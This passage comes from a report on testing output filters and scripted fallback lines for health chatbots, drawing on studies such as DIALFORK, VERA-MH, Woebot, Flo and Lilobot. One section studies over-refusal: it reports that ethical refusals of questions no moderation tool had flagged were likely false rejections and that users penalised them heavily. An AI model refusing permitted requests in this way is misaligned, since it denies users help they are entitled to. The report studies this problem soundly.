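Precision depends on how common bad drafts are. If *b* is the share of drafts that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)).

With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the results are:

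| Bad drafts per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 1 | 2% |

Test sets often contain half good replies and half bad, so before release a developer is likely to see figures like those in the first row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against faked audio and video, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true rate is seldom known. It also suggests limiting checks to the moments that matter most, where bad cases are more common. A sleep chatbot could do this by running its slowest medicine check only after the user has mentioned a medicine, though it would then miss medicine advice that the model gives unprompted.

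Low precision may still be acceptable, depending on the violation. In the worked case, the filter makes between five and six false rejections for every violation it stops. Given the harm false rejections do to a conversation, that ratio seems acceptable for stopping advice on doses, but too high for stopping an exercise offered two messages early.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because bad drafts are rare. If the test set contains only ten bad drafts and the filter catches nine, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If 1% of drafts are bad, people would have to label about 10,000 to find 100 bad ones. Teams therefore write bad drafts themselves or have a model write them. They can measure sensitivity on those and specificity on ordinary drafts, but the measured sensitivity will be too high if the invented violations are more obvious than real ones.

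### A crisis filter on two sets of messages

The health company Verily built an input filter that detects mental-health crises in users' messages. Its results don't measure how well a filter checks a chatbot's drafts, but they illustrate how much a score can depend on the test set. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA on two test sets, both labelled by clinicians. The first had 1,800 messages written by language models, and the second had 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset. Half the messages in each set involved a crisis.

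| Filter | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision if 1% of messages are crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 56% |
| OpenAI | Verily | 41.9% | 99.9% | 81% |
| NVIDIA | Verily | 75.9% | 75.6% | 3% |
| Verily | NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% | 7% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | 88.2% | 89.9% | 8% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 7% |

On Verily's own messages, its filter missed 9 crises, while OpenAI's missed 523 and NVIDIA's missed 217. Part of that gap comes from categories such as neglect, which the general filters weren't designed to detect. But even on messages about suicide, which all three should catch, Verily's filter caught 94%, compared with 76% for NVIDIA's and 68% for OpenAI's.

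On the second test set, Verily's filter still caught nearly every crisis, but its specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. That drop would reduce its precision from 56% to 7%, making the three filters practically indistinguishable on that measure. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people must review the alerts.

The first set was probably too easy. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger outright. The other half of the set was about things like appointments, insurance and test results, and few of those messages resemble a sleepless person complaining about her life. The remark that it would be easier not to wake up belongs to the ambiguous 9%. All the test messages were also presented singly, without a surrounding conversation. Verily paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors worked for the company and held shares in it.

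### Planting procedural errors

None of those messages tests whether a checker notices a reply that comes at the wrong step. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) built a large test for this in *DIALFORK*. They started with 24 tasks, such as booking a flat viewing or a doctor's appointment, each with a written workflow. Two copies of a language model played the assistant and the customer, producing 2,134 conversations that followed the workflows.

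They then replayed each conversation with the same random seed, so that it began the same way, and gave the assistant a bad instruction at one of four points. The instruction made it follow the wrong workflow, repeat or skip steps, pursue a different goal, or add a competing goal such as confirming every detail. Four errors at four points gave 16 faulty versions of each conversation, and 36,278 conversations in all. In one example, the assistant says it has booked a viewing before the customer has chosen a flat. The sentence is fluent and polite, and nothing in it would trigger a content filter.

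Thirty people read a sample of conversations, each paired with a bad instruction, and judged whether the assistant had carried it out. They said it had in 91% of the faulty conversations, where the assistant had received the instruction, and in only 8% of the sound ones, where it had not. The planted errors are therefore mostly real and noticeable.

Burdisso and colleagues next tested whether programs could find the first wrong turn:

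| Checker | Faulty conversations flagged | Sound conversations flagged | Average distance from the first wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detectors, reading turn by turn | 93–95% | 12–16% | 1.9–2.2 turns |
| Language models with the whole transcript | 72–83% | 10–30% | 4.5–6.5 turns |
| Language models with the transcript and workflow | 93–97% | 17–82% | 1.8–2.6 turns |

The statistical detectors learn the usual order of different kinds of turns from sound conversations and flag unlikely sequences. Giving the language models the workflow helped them find errors, but all five also raised more false alarms, perhaps because they treated harmless departures from the workflow as faults. A few of these alarms may also have been correct, since the human judges gave the sound conversations an average of 94 out of 100 for following the workflow.

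For an output filter, finding the right turn matters as much as flagging the right conversation. A conversation counts as flagged even if the checker picks the wrong turn, but a filter that reacts two turns late has already let the user read the bad reply.

The false-alarm rate in the worked case is also worse than it looks beside the one Burdisso and colleagues report, because they count false alarms per conversation, and a sound conversation had about eight assistant turns. If its errors were independent, a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts would make at least one false rejection in 34% of eight-reply conversations. To keep that figure at 12%, it could reject only about 1.6% of good drafts.

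The detectors also show why a developer should keep some labelled conversations aside, as the Jev study did when it tuned its thresholds. Burdisso and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on the training conversations, but the rate was two to three times as high on new conversations from the same source.

These checkers had to infer the current step from the text, whereas a flowchart filter stores it. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a program can audit transcripts than of how well a working filter would perform. Burdisso and colleagues advise against relying on detectors in settings such as clinical intake if the detectors have been tested only on the team's data. But their method is easy to copy. The sleep chatbot's developer could replay a conversation up to the second step, instruct the model to offer an exercise, and see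 whether the filter rejects the reply.

### Applying written rules

When a second language model does the checking, a developer also wants to know how reliably it can apply rules it has just read. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, each with a written policy, and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level had about 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions. The hardest policies had about 33 rules and used invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety.

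GPT-5.5, the best model overall, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at the first level, with 58.1%. Both companies have since released stronger models, which would presumably score higher.

Exact match is a demanding standard because a single error among 16 or 29 rules makes the whole list count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly a little over 96% of the time would get roughly GPT-5.5's scores at both of the first two levels. The drop between those levels may therefore come largely from the longer list rather than the exceptions. The third level is also harder per rule, with an accuracy of about 94% by the same calculation.

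The sleep chatbot's filter should do much better than these scores suggest, because it has only two content rules to check and needs to find only one broken rule to reject a draft. But the average conversation in the test broke more than five rules, so we can learn little from the scores about how often a model would reject a draft that breaks none.

When asked about one rule at a time and given the relevant context, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model made for this kind of checking, improved from 2.0% to 42.3% exact matches at the second level. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.3% to 51.5% at that level but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at the first. A developer using a smaller model should probably ask one question per rule, even though this costs more than the single combined call in GOV.UK Chat.

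The second finding is that models with independent rules often reacted to a keyword regardless of who had made the claim or whether the sentence denied it. In the sleep chatbot, such a model might reject "Your sister may think half a pill is fine, but please ask a pharmacist first," so the labelled set should include drafts like this.

### Testers and simulated users

Testers have to hold whole conversations with the chatbot to find problems that single drafts can't reveal, such as a loop of scripted lines or a state that goes wrong at the third message and causes trouble at the tenth. Humans or language models can play invented users, called personas, in these conversations.

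*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to test how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Clinicians helped define 100 personas: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. The ten personas without risk are a useful control, because a chatbot that sent everyone to a crisis line would otherwise appear to perform very well.

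A second model grades the conversations by working through a flowchart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The flowchart made the grades more consistent, and it shows which failure caused a bad grade. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with one another. Testing one chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026. The method grades only the text of the replies, so it gives no credit for an alert that reaches staff another way.

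Early versions of the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues had to instruct them to write more like the personas and to leave when the chatbot stopped being helpful. Many then left, apparently frustrated. Such simulated users could help find places where a flowchart filter repeats itself.

Relying on error rates from tests with simulated customers is risky. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined a customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed. Real people then attempted 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with American participants only 39.0% of the time. On tasks where all five simulated attempts had failed,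 it succeeded with the Americans 30.8% of the time. Some of this last gap may be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose those tasks for their failures.

The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group. The agent had no output filter, but a filter's classifiers also have to interpret how people write. If a team tests the sleep chatbot only with simulated users, the false rejections the team misses may mainly affect people who write differently from a language model.

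Simulations are an even weaker test of realism. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers matched real ones in the number of tasks completed and turns taken, but model judges overestimated how satisfied people were and how helpful they found the assistant.

### The Woebot trial

The Woebot trial is the best example of a study in which real people used a system with an output check and the team then read everything the model had written. Campellone and colleagues recruited 160 participants across the United States in October 2023 and randomly assigned 81 to the generative version and 79 to the rule-based one. They excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

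The generative version checked both what went into the model and what came out. One classifier looked for signs that users might harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the program offered a list of helplines instead of sending the message to the model. Another classifier steered users who went off topic back to the exercise. The prompt instructed the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. Microsoft's content filter checked both the prompt and the reply, in addition to Woebot's own format and word checks.

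Before the trial, testers played 42 personas, each with a name, an age, a brief history, a current mood and three negative thoughts to work through with the chatbot. The testers saw no violations. After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. They found no reply that broke the rules.

They did find four undesirable replies. Three came from one session, in which a user wrote in Spanish and the chatbot answered in Spanish. In the fourth, a user mentioned only a hangover, and the chatbot remarked that this can mean having had a good time. The paper counts the Spanish replies as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its discussion of limitations, so the finding of "no failures" depended on a judgment about what the rules covered.

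Satisfaction was similar, at 23.5 out of 32 for the generative version and 24.0 for the rule-based one. The trial was too small to show that they were equal, because individual scores varied enough that either version could be better by a point or so.

If replies fail independently, zero failures in 2,207 replies puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at about 0.14%. With a probability *p* that each reply breaks a rule, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^2,207, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.14%. For any large number *n* of clean results, the limit is close to 3/*n*. A service with a failure rate just under 0.14% would send nearly 1,400 bad replies in a million, but would still have had about a 5% chance of a clean trial.

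Replies to the same user aren't independent, so the true limit is higher. For example, one person's choice of language caused all three Spanish replies. The 81 participants received about 27 generated replies each. In the extreme case, where each user's replies are either all bad or all good, the trial would amount to only 81 observations, and the limit would be 3/81, or 3.7%. The true limit is between 0.14% and 3.7%, probably much nearer the lower end.

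The clean result also describes the whole system, so it doesn't show how often the output check acted or whether it was right. The model might have written no bad drafts, making the check unnecessary, or it might have written 50 and the check caught them all. The check might also have rejected 200 good drafts, and the final replies would look just as clean. To tell these cases apart, a team has to save every rejected draft and have people label those as well. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes the safeguards one at a time, which would measure each one's contribution.

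The reviewers and authors all worked for Woebot's maker, and the reviewers knew that every reply they read came from its new product. The results are also a poor guide to a chatbot built today. A current model would probably follow the prompt's rules more reliably than the obsolete text-davinci-003, but it would write longer and more varied replies if the developer let it.

### Reviewing conversations after release

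Flo's experience is a good reason to keep reading conversations after a chatbot has passed its tests. Besides the chatbot, McGee and colleagues built a second model, the Critic, which flagged doubtful replies for clinicians without blocking them. On the replies written for the 44 rules, the Critic had a precision of 84% and a sensitivity of 96%. They then released the chatbot to about 3% of eligible users. When clinicians read the real conversations, they found inaccurate and potentially unsafe replies that the Critic hadn't consistently flagged. The team concluded that it couldn't rely on the Critic alone to select what people should review.

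Clinicians judged 47 of 5,195 conversations (0.9%) to contain clinically inaccurate replies and none to contain replies likely to cause major harm. The team had set a limit of 0.02% for major harm and reported that the chatbot met it at every stage. But the first stage that applied this limit had only 820 replies, and zero failures in 820 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.37%. Zero failures in all 5,195 conversations is still consistent with a rate of 0.06%, three times the limit. The team would have needed about 15,000 conversations without major harm to support its claim. All nine authors worked for Flo as employees or consultants.

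In the worked case, reviewers could measure the filter's precision by reading all 59 rejected drafts, which would take an hour or two. To find the one missed violation, they might have to read all 940 accepted drafts. Flo planned to review at most 50 randomly chosen conversations per week after a full release, along with those that users or the Critic had flagged. If 0.9% of conversations contain an error, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors in nearly two weeks out of three. It would be more efficient to sample heavily from risky turns, such as those where the user mentions a medicine, and lightly from the rest.

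The team should repeat the review whenever the model changes, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose the sleep chatbot's developer switches to a better model that writes one bad draft per 1,000 instead of ten. Users are safer, but the filter still rejects about 50 good drafts per 1,000, and its precision falls from 15% to 2%. The developer may then reasonably decide to loosen some rules.

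## How much realism is lost when scripted lines replace replies?

Nobody seems to have measured the loss of realism directly. To do so, researchers would have to let people talk to a chatbot or training simulator with a flowchart-based filter, record how often the filter rejected a draft, and ask people what they thought of the scripted lines. Published studies cover only parts of this, so any estimate of the loss is an inference.

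Xu and colleagues built the chatbots closest to this design, with stock replies but no flowchart. Raters chose which of two whole chatbots they would rather talk to for a long conversation, so their choices don't isolate the effect of the stock replies.

Two recent benchmarks use almost the same procedure as the filter. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) and in one experiment by Dokme and Heck, a model rewrites a simulated user's messages in more natural language. A program checks that each rewrite has kept the facts, allows one retry, and substitutes a rule-based line if the retry also fails. Another language model reads the result, so the benchmarks can't show how such lines seem to a human reader.

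### How a scripted line can jar

Suppose the sleep chatbot has reached its second step, and the user writes, "Four hours again. I cried in the car park before work." The model's draft mentions the crying but also offers an exercise, so the filter rejects it. The user instead sees, "Thank you for telling me. Before we try anything, I need to ask a few questions about your safety." This line is polite and follows the flowchart, but it doesn't mention the crying, which was the most important thing she wrote.

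Repeating a scripted line can spoil its first use as well as its second. If a user reads "Thank you for telling me" and then sees the same line three messages later, she can tell that neither thank-you had anything to do with her.

A change of tone or length is subtler. If the model has been writing two or three informal sentences at a time, with phrases such as "ugh, that's rough", a scripted line such as "Please indicate how many nights per week you experience difficulty sleeping" would seem to come from a different speaker. The same line wouldn't stand out in a chatbot that always wrote that way.

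A scripted line can also contradict an earlier reply. Suppose a user mentions that she doesn't drive, and the model answers, "Good to know, I'll skip the driving question." Then, during the screening, the filter rejects a draft and substitutes a scripted line that asks whether she ever feels sleepy at the wheel. The program can avoid this if it has stored that she doesn't drive and chooses its lines accordingly, but it can't store every small promise the model makes.

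The right length for a scripted line depends on how long the model's own replies are. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, had ten language models play patients with breathing problems and answer the same questions that people playing patients had answered. The people averaged 12.9 words per reply, GPT-4o 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and the older Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. A scripted line of a dozen words would be about as long as a typical reply from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but would seem curt among replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mixtral-8x7B. Someone therefore has to reread the scripted lines whenever the developer changes the model, even if the flowchart stays the same.

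All ten models also gave answers that were closer in meaning to the questions than the people's answers were. A scripted line that strays from the question will therefore stand out among replies that keep closely to it, even though people stray too.

One evasive line is unlikely to ruin a long conversation, because real conversations contain plenty of lapses. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, independent judges read messages from public conversations with the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022. They found that in ordinary conversations, 5.8% of the chatbot's messages and 9.1% of the users' messages ignored the previous turn.

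### How often it would happen

If the filter rejects each draft with probability *r*, independently of the others, and always substitutes a scripted line, the chance that a conversation of *n* replies contains at least one scripted line is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

For 20 replies, this gives:

| Rejection rate | Average scripted lines | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
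| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 61% |

A rejection rate that seems low can therefore affect most conversations. The last column is relevant to repetition because a user must see at least two scripted lines before one can repeat another.

These figures change if rejections are concentrated among a few users. If nine users in ten have a rejection rate of 1%, and the tenth, who keeps bringing up pills, has a rate of 41%, the average is still 5%, but only 26% of conversations contain a scripted line. A developer who looks only at the average won't see that the tenth user reads about eight scripted lines, which makes the chatbot close to a scripted one for her.

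Users won't notice every substitution. If half the scripted lines pass as ordinary replies, a 5% rejection rate produces a noticeable line in 40% of conversations instead of 64%. Better scripted lines can therefore help as much as a better filter, since halving the share of noticeable lines lowers this figure as much as halving the rejection rate.

Complaints are a poor measure of what users notice. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a feedback menu that let users mark a reply as "Off Topic / Ignoring me". Users marked only about 0.8% of replies this way, whereas independent judges found that 6.4% of replies across all conversations ignored the previous turn. Most people either didn't mind or didn't bother to click. The button could still help compare scripted lines with generated ones, as long as users are about equally reluctant to report both.

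A filter could easily cause more repetition than the model does. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), two clinical educators checked 1,094 exchanges with patients played by GPT-4o. They judged 96.6% of the exchanges successful and found inappropriate repetition in about 0.26%. If a filter rejected 5% of replies and had only one scripted line, about 1.8% of replies in a 20-reply conversation would repeat a scripted line already used, seven times the model's own rate. With a 2% rejection rate, the figure would be about 0.34%, close to the model's rate.

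In the same study, 50 psychology students tried to tell patients played by GPT-4o from patients played by people. Without help, they recognised only 32% of the generated dialogues. The figure rose to 52% among students who had read a short hint that computers tend to write formally, avoid "um" and rarely repeat words. An obviously scripted line might similarly make users more suspicious of the replies that follow, though nobody seems to have tested this.

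### The Lilobot experiment

Lilobot, a training simulator from Delft University of Technology, provides the best evidence on how people react to scripted and generated replies over a whole conversation. It simulates a child who has been bullied at school and contacts a helpline. The trainee has to follow five phases: build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal, work towards it and close the conversation. If the trainee skips ahead, for instance by giving advice too early, the child may leave.

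The original version is rule-based. It matches the trainee's message to a list of known intentions, updates a model of the child's beliefs and desires, and picks one of four prewritten replies at random. If it doesn't recognise the message, it uses a default line tied to what the child currently wants, such as "I want you to call my school." This is much like a filter with one scripted line per state, except that the trigger is an unrecognised message rather than a rejected draft.

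*Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Denga, 2025) reports that counsellors at the Dutch children's helpline who had tried an early version found it realistic and learned from it. But they also found the conversation not very natural and the answers repetitive, and sometimes the simulated child didn't reply at all.

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to match the trainee's messages to intentions, write replies in the style of the four prewritten ones, and replace the default lines with replies written to fit the conversation. Rules still controlled the simulated child's beliefs and desires. No output filter checked the generated replies, so the experiment compares a scripted simulator with a generative one but doesn't test the effect of replacing generated replies with scripted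 lines.

The researchers recruited 37 adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to play the counsellor. Each participant talked to both versions for 15 minutes, in random order and with a different bullying scenario each time. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers slowed the rule-based version to match the other, so both took 15 to 25 seconds to answer. Participants then rated each version on a scale from −3 to +3:

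| Measure | Scripted | Generated | Probability that generated is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability: human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 97.5% |
| Believability: natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 90.5% |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.13 | 0.86 | 98.8% |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 84.5% |
| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 99.1% |

Asked to choose, 26 of the 37 preferred the generative version.

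The probabilities come from a Bayesian analysis, but the researchers had preregistered a conventional significance test. In that test, the differences in human-like behaviour and attitude were significant, while those in natural behaviour and engagement were not. The result for believability is weaker than the paper's summary suggests because it depends on one of two measures.

Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest that engagement may have differed so little because both versions scored high. Comforting a bullied child is absorbing, even when the child's replies are clumsy. Several participants' comments support this explanation.

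In the written comments, six participants mentioned emotional engagement with the generative version and one with the scripted version. Seven found the scripted version's responses unnatural, and four said the same of the generative version's. Denga summarises the scripted version as "scripted and boring", but the published count includes only one comment about scripted responses, and one about boredom for each version. Slowness drew far more complaints than either, with ten about the scripted version and six about the generative one. A filter that regenerates replies to avoid a scripted line could therefore make a conversation feel less real by making the user wait.

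### Does the line matter, or its fit?

Before the experiment, Al Owayyed and colleagues asked four people to rate eight scripted replies and sixteen generated ones without knowing which were which. The raters saw each reply with the conversation that led up to it and judged whether the reply was coherent, made sense and addressed the counsellor's message. On a scale from 1 to 7, the scripted replies averaged 6.28 and the generated ones 6.30.

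Participants who had whole conversations clearly preferred the generative version, but raters who judged single lines scored its lines no higher than the scripted ones. A natural explanation is that repetition and how well a line fits the conversation matter more than the quality of the line itself. The choice of lines supports this, because raters saw only scripted answers prepared for the situation, never default lines, and saw each line once. Participants who talked to the rule-based system also got default lines in odd places and stock replies that could repeat.

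The rating test is weak evidence. Agreement among the raters was poor, below 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the four raters had median ratings of 6.5 or 7, which left little room on the scale for a better line to score higher. All four were students or recent graduates in medicine or computing, and a counsellor might have noticed differences that they missed.

The two versions also differed in how well they recognised the trainee's intentions. In a small test, the language model recognised all 14, while the rule-based system recognised 12. A misread message can send the simulated child down the wrong conversation path, and seven participants complained of abrupt endings with the scripted version, against three with the generative one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition, which a filter's scripted lines would not affect.

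*Graphing the Everyday* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the lines were generated but fit badly. Its voice agent used a language model to ask people about their daily routines, but it had a fixed task to complete. Participants often called the conversation natural, yet when they pushed back, the agent tended to repeat itself instead of adapting. Fluent wording didn't make up for this with one participant, who had told the agent many times that he didn't need help, "but it insists on giving a time."

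These results make it likely that a scripted line's fit with the situation matters more than its polish, though no experiment has varied the two separately. Plain lines written for each common situation are therefore likely to work better than one polished line used for all of them.

The Lilobot results also allow a rough estimate of the loss. Moving from scripted to generated replies raised attitude by 0.73 points. If the loss were proportional to the share of scripted lines, a filter that substitutes 5% of replies would lower attitude by about 0.04 points, far too little for a study of 37 people to detect. The true loss is probably larger, because substitutions tend to happen on difficult turns. When a user asks about pills or mentions not wanting to wake up, she is likely to care more than usual about whether the chatbot has understood her.

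### Refusals and moderation

Some scripted lines are refusals, such as "I can't advise on medicines." People dislike these much more than the small estimate above would suggest. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better answer. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds, which include safety and legality, won 8% overall and 4% when the other model simply answered.

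Ethical refusals did better when they were longer and closer in meaning to the user's question. They also did better when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the question as harmful, winning 11% of comparisons instead of 7%. But 70% of ethical refusals answered questions the tool had not flagged. Many of these refusals were probably false rejections in effect, and users penalised them most.

The sleep chatbot's writer could replace "I can't advise on medicines" with "I don't know enough about your health to say whether a medicine is safe for you, but a pharmacist can check." Users are likely to respond better to the second line, which gives a reason, stays on the subject and presents the refusal as a limit on what the chatbot knows. The evidence for this is only correlational, because the two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of question.

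The numbers don't apply directly to a filter. Chatbot Arena's users saw the refusal next to another model's answer, while the sleep chatbot's user never sees the rejected draft. Pasch also excluded conversations of more than one turn, so the data can't show whether a refusal makes the rest of a conversation worse. And many scripted lines aren't refusals. For example, "Before we try anything, I need to ask a few questions" only postpones the help.

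Moderation can coincide with greater enjoyment. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned new users of the Chai chat app to different models and counted how many returned after 30 days. Compared with the baseline, 27.6% more users returned with one unmoderated model, and 34.5% more returned with the same model plus a layer that rejected unsafe messages. The moderated version thus kept about 5% more users than the unmoderated one.

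This result is useful but weak evidence against the idea that every rejection drives people away. The researchers worked for Chai, and they report neither the number of users in each group nor a margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance. They also don't explain what users saw in place of a rejected message. Higher retention doesn't necessarily mean more realism, since people may return to a chatbot because it is pleasant or habit-forming. The same paper cites the earlier work by Xu and colleagues as finding little correlation between a chatbot's safety and how engaging people found it.

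### When the draft is no better

All of this assumes that the rejected draft would have been more realistic than the scripted line. Sometimes it wouldn't have been.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had a language model write an alternative to each of the character's scripted replies in a 23-turn negotiation exercise from a company that makes training software. Thirty-eight people compared the two versions, each judging about half the turns. A majority preferred the generated reply at only three of the 23 turns, and at one turn only 5% preferred it.

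Average ratings for overall quality didn't differ significantly between scripted and generated replies, but the trends did. Ratings of scripted replies rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of generated ones fell. On a five-point scale, the difference shifted in favor of scripted replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 over the whole exercise. A language model acting as judge found a similar pattern in three other scenarios, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. People's direct preferences showed no clear trend over the conversation.

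This result is weaker evidence for a filter's scripted lines than it appears, because the trainee's side of the conversation came from the same script. The writers knew exactly which message each reply would answer, which is never true of a filter's lines. The result shows how good a scripted line can be when it fits the conversation, so it agrees fairly well with the Lilobot evidence. The model was also small, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on 90 of the company's scenarios. Current models would probably do better over 23 turns.

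Unfiltered models have faults of their own when they play a character. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, created 60 conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now obsolete, played a patient with a cough or diabetes. Three physicians rated each one, which gave 180 sets of ratings. Authenticity averaged a respectable 4.7 out of 6, but the physicians often noted the same weaknesses:

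| What made the patient less authentic | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Wordy, or unusual vocabulary | 52% |
| Too agreeable | 31% |
| Repeated the question in the answer | 26% |
| Too easily convinced by the clinician | 19% |
| Not bothered by poor communication | 18% |

The physicians were the investigators themselves, and their agreement on overall authenticity was only fair (0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Still, the strength they noted most often supports their list of weaknesses. In 59% of ratings, they noted that the patient had become more authentic by stating a preference, making a clear choice or challenging a recommendation.

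A scripted line can make a simulated patient more realistic. Suppose the patient in the case description dislikes new medicines, but the model drafts, "That sounds like a wonderful plan, doctor. I'll start the tablets tonight." A filter could replace this with "I'd really rather not take another pill," which is shorter, less agreeable and truer to the character. In about 3% of the ratings by Cook and colleagues, the physicians noted that the patient had started to play the doctor, and almost any scripted line would be more realistic than that.

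The reverse arrangement, in which a language model checks scripted replies, also exists. *Enhancing Virtual Human Interactions by Designing a Real-Time Dialog Filter* (2024) used one of OpenAI's GPT models to detect nonsensical replies from a rule-based character. The model classified 78% of replies correctly and had an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a maximum of 1). These figures don't show whether users found the filtered conversations more convincing.

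A developer could run the same kind of check on a scripted line just before showing it. If "Thank you for telling me" doesn't suit the user's last message, the program could try another approved line for the same step. With an error rate of 22%, the program would often choose a poor line, but this would make the conversation less realistic without making it less safe, because a person would have approved every line.

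### Simulators and health services

Lost realism does more harm in a simulator than in most health services, because trainees learn from the simulator's replies. Suppose a trainee counsellor asks the simulated bullied child how he feels, and the filter wrongly replaces a good draft reply with the scripted line "I want you to call my school." The trainee may conclude that asking about feelings doesn't work, which is the opposite of what the exercise should teach. She can't easily recognise the error, because real children also dodge questions.

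The two instructional designers whom Lu, Jeuring and Gatt interviewed had similar concerns. They thought that awkward phrasing disrupted the trainee's immersion, and they criticised replies that contradicted the scenario, even when those replies sounded realistic. They also wanted replies to nudge the trainee towards the lesson. A scripted line can do this better than a generated one, but it can mislead the trainee if it appears at the wrong moment.

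Users of a health service know that they are talking to a program, and they mostly want it to help. Woebot's generative and rule-based versions received nearly equal satisfaction scores, so users may put up with some stiffness. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review, describes a similar result with FitTrack, an older program that encouraged exercise. Users enjoyed a version with a more personal manner, but it didn't make them significantly more active than a plainer version. They also found the program's repetitiveness annoying. In a later study, its designers reduced the repetition and had the program tell stories. People stayed engaged longer, but the effect on their behaviour was negative.

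These results are a reason not to treat realism as a measure of whether a health chatbot works. If the sleep chatbot's developer has to choose, a slightly wooden conversation is better than a higher risk of bad advice about pills. However, the results don't show that repetition is good for people, because the later study changed two things at once.

Realism matters to a health service when a user reveals something difficult. If she writes that she has been taking her sister's pills and the scripted reply ignores it, she may not bring it up again. The program might have recorded the pills correctly, but the service won't learn how many she takes or whether she has started taking them before driving.

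## Is it better to check replies afterwards or to guide the model beforehand?

A developer can use both methods. Guiding the model beforehand makes bad drafts rarer, so users see fewer scripted lines. For example, the sleep chatbot's developer might have prevented the early breathing exercise by telling the model that the screening hadn't happened yet. A filter then catches some of the bad drafts that the model still writes.

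The main ways to guide or constrain a model differ in how much they leave to it:

| Method | What the model does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole flowchart in the prompt | works out the current step and writes a reply | it loses its place or overlooks a rule |
| Current step only | writes a reply for a step that a program has chosen | it adds something the step doesn't allow, or the program has the wrong step |
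| Template | puts a line chosen by rules into its own words | it adds to the template or drops part of it |
| Limited output | picks from permitted words or sentences | it picks a permitted sentence that doesn't suit the moment |
| Training on the procedure | any of the above, after learning from examples | it makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations |

A model that writes freely, even from a template or after training, can always add a sentence about pills, so its replies need a final check wherever such a sentence could do harm. If the model can only choose sentences that a person has approved, the developer can drop the content rules, but the chosen sentence may still belong to a different step of the flowchart.

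### The whole flowchart or the current step

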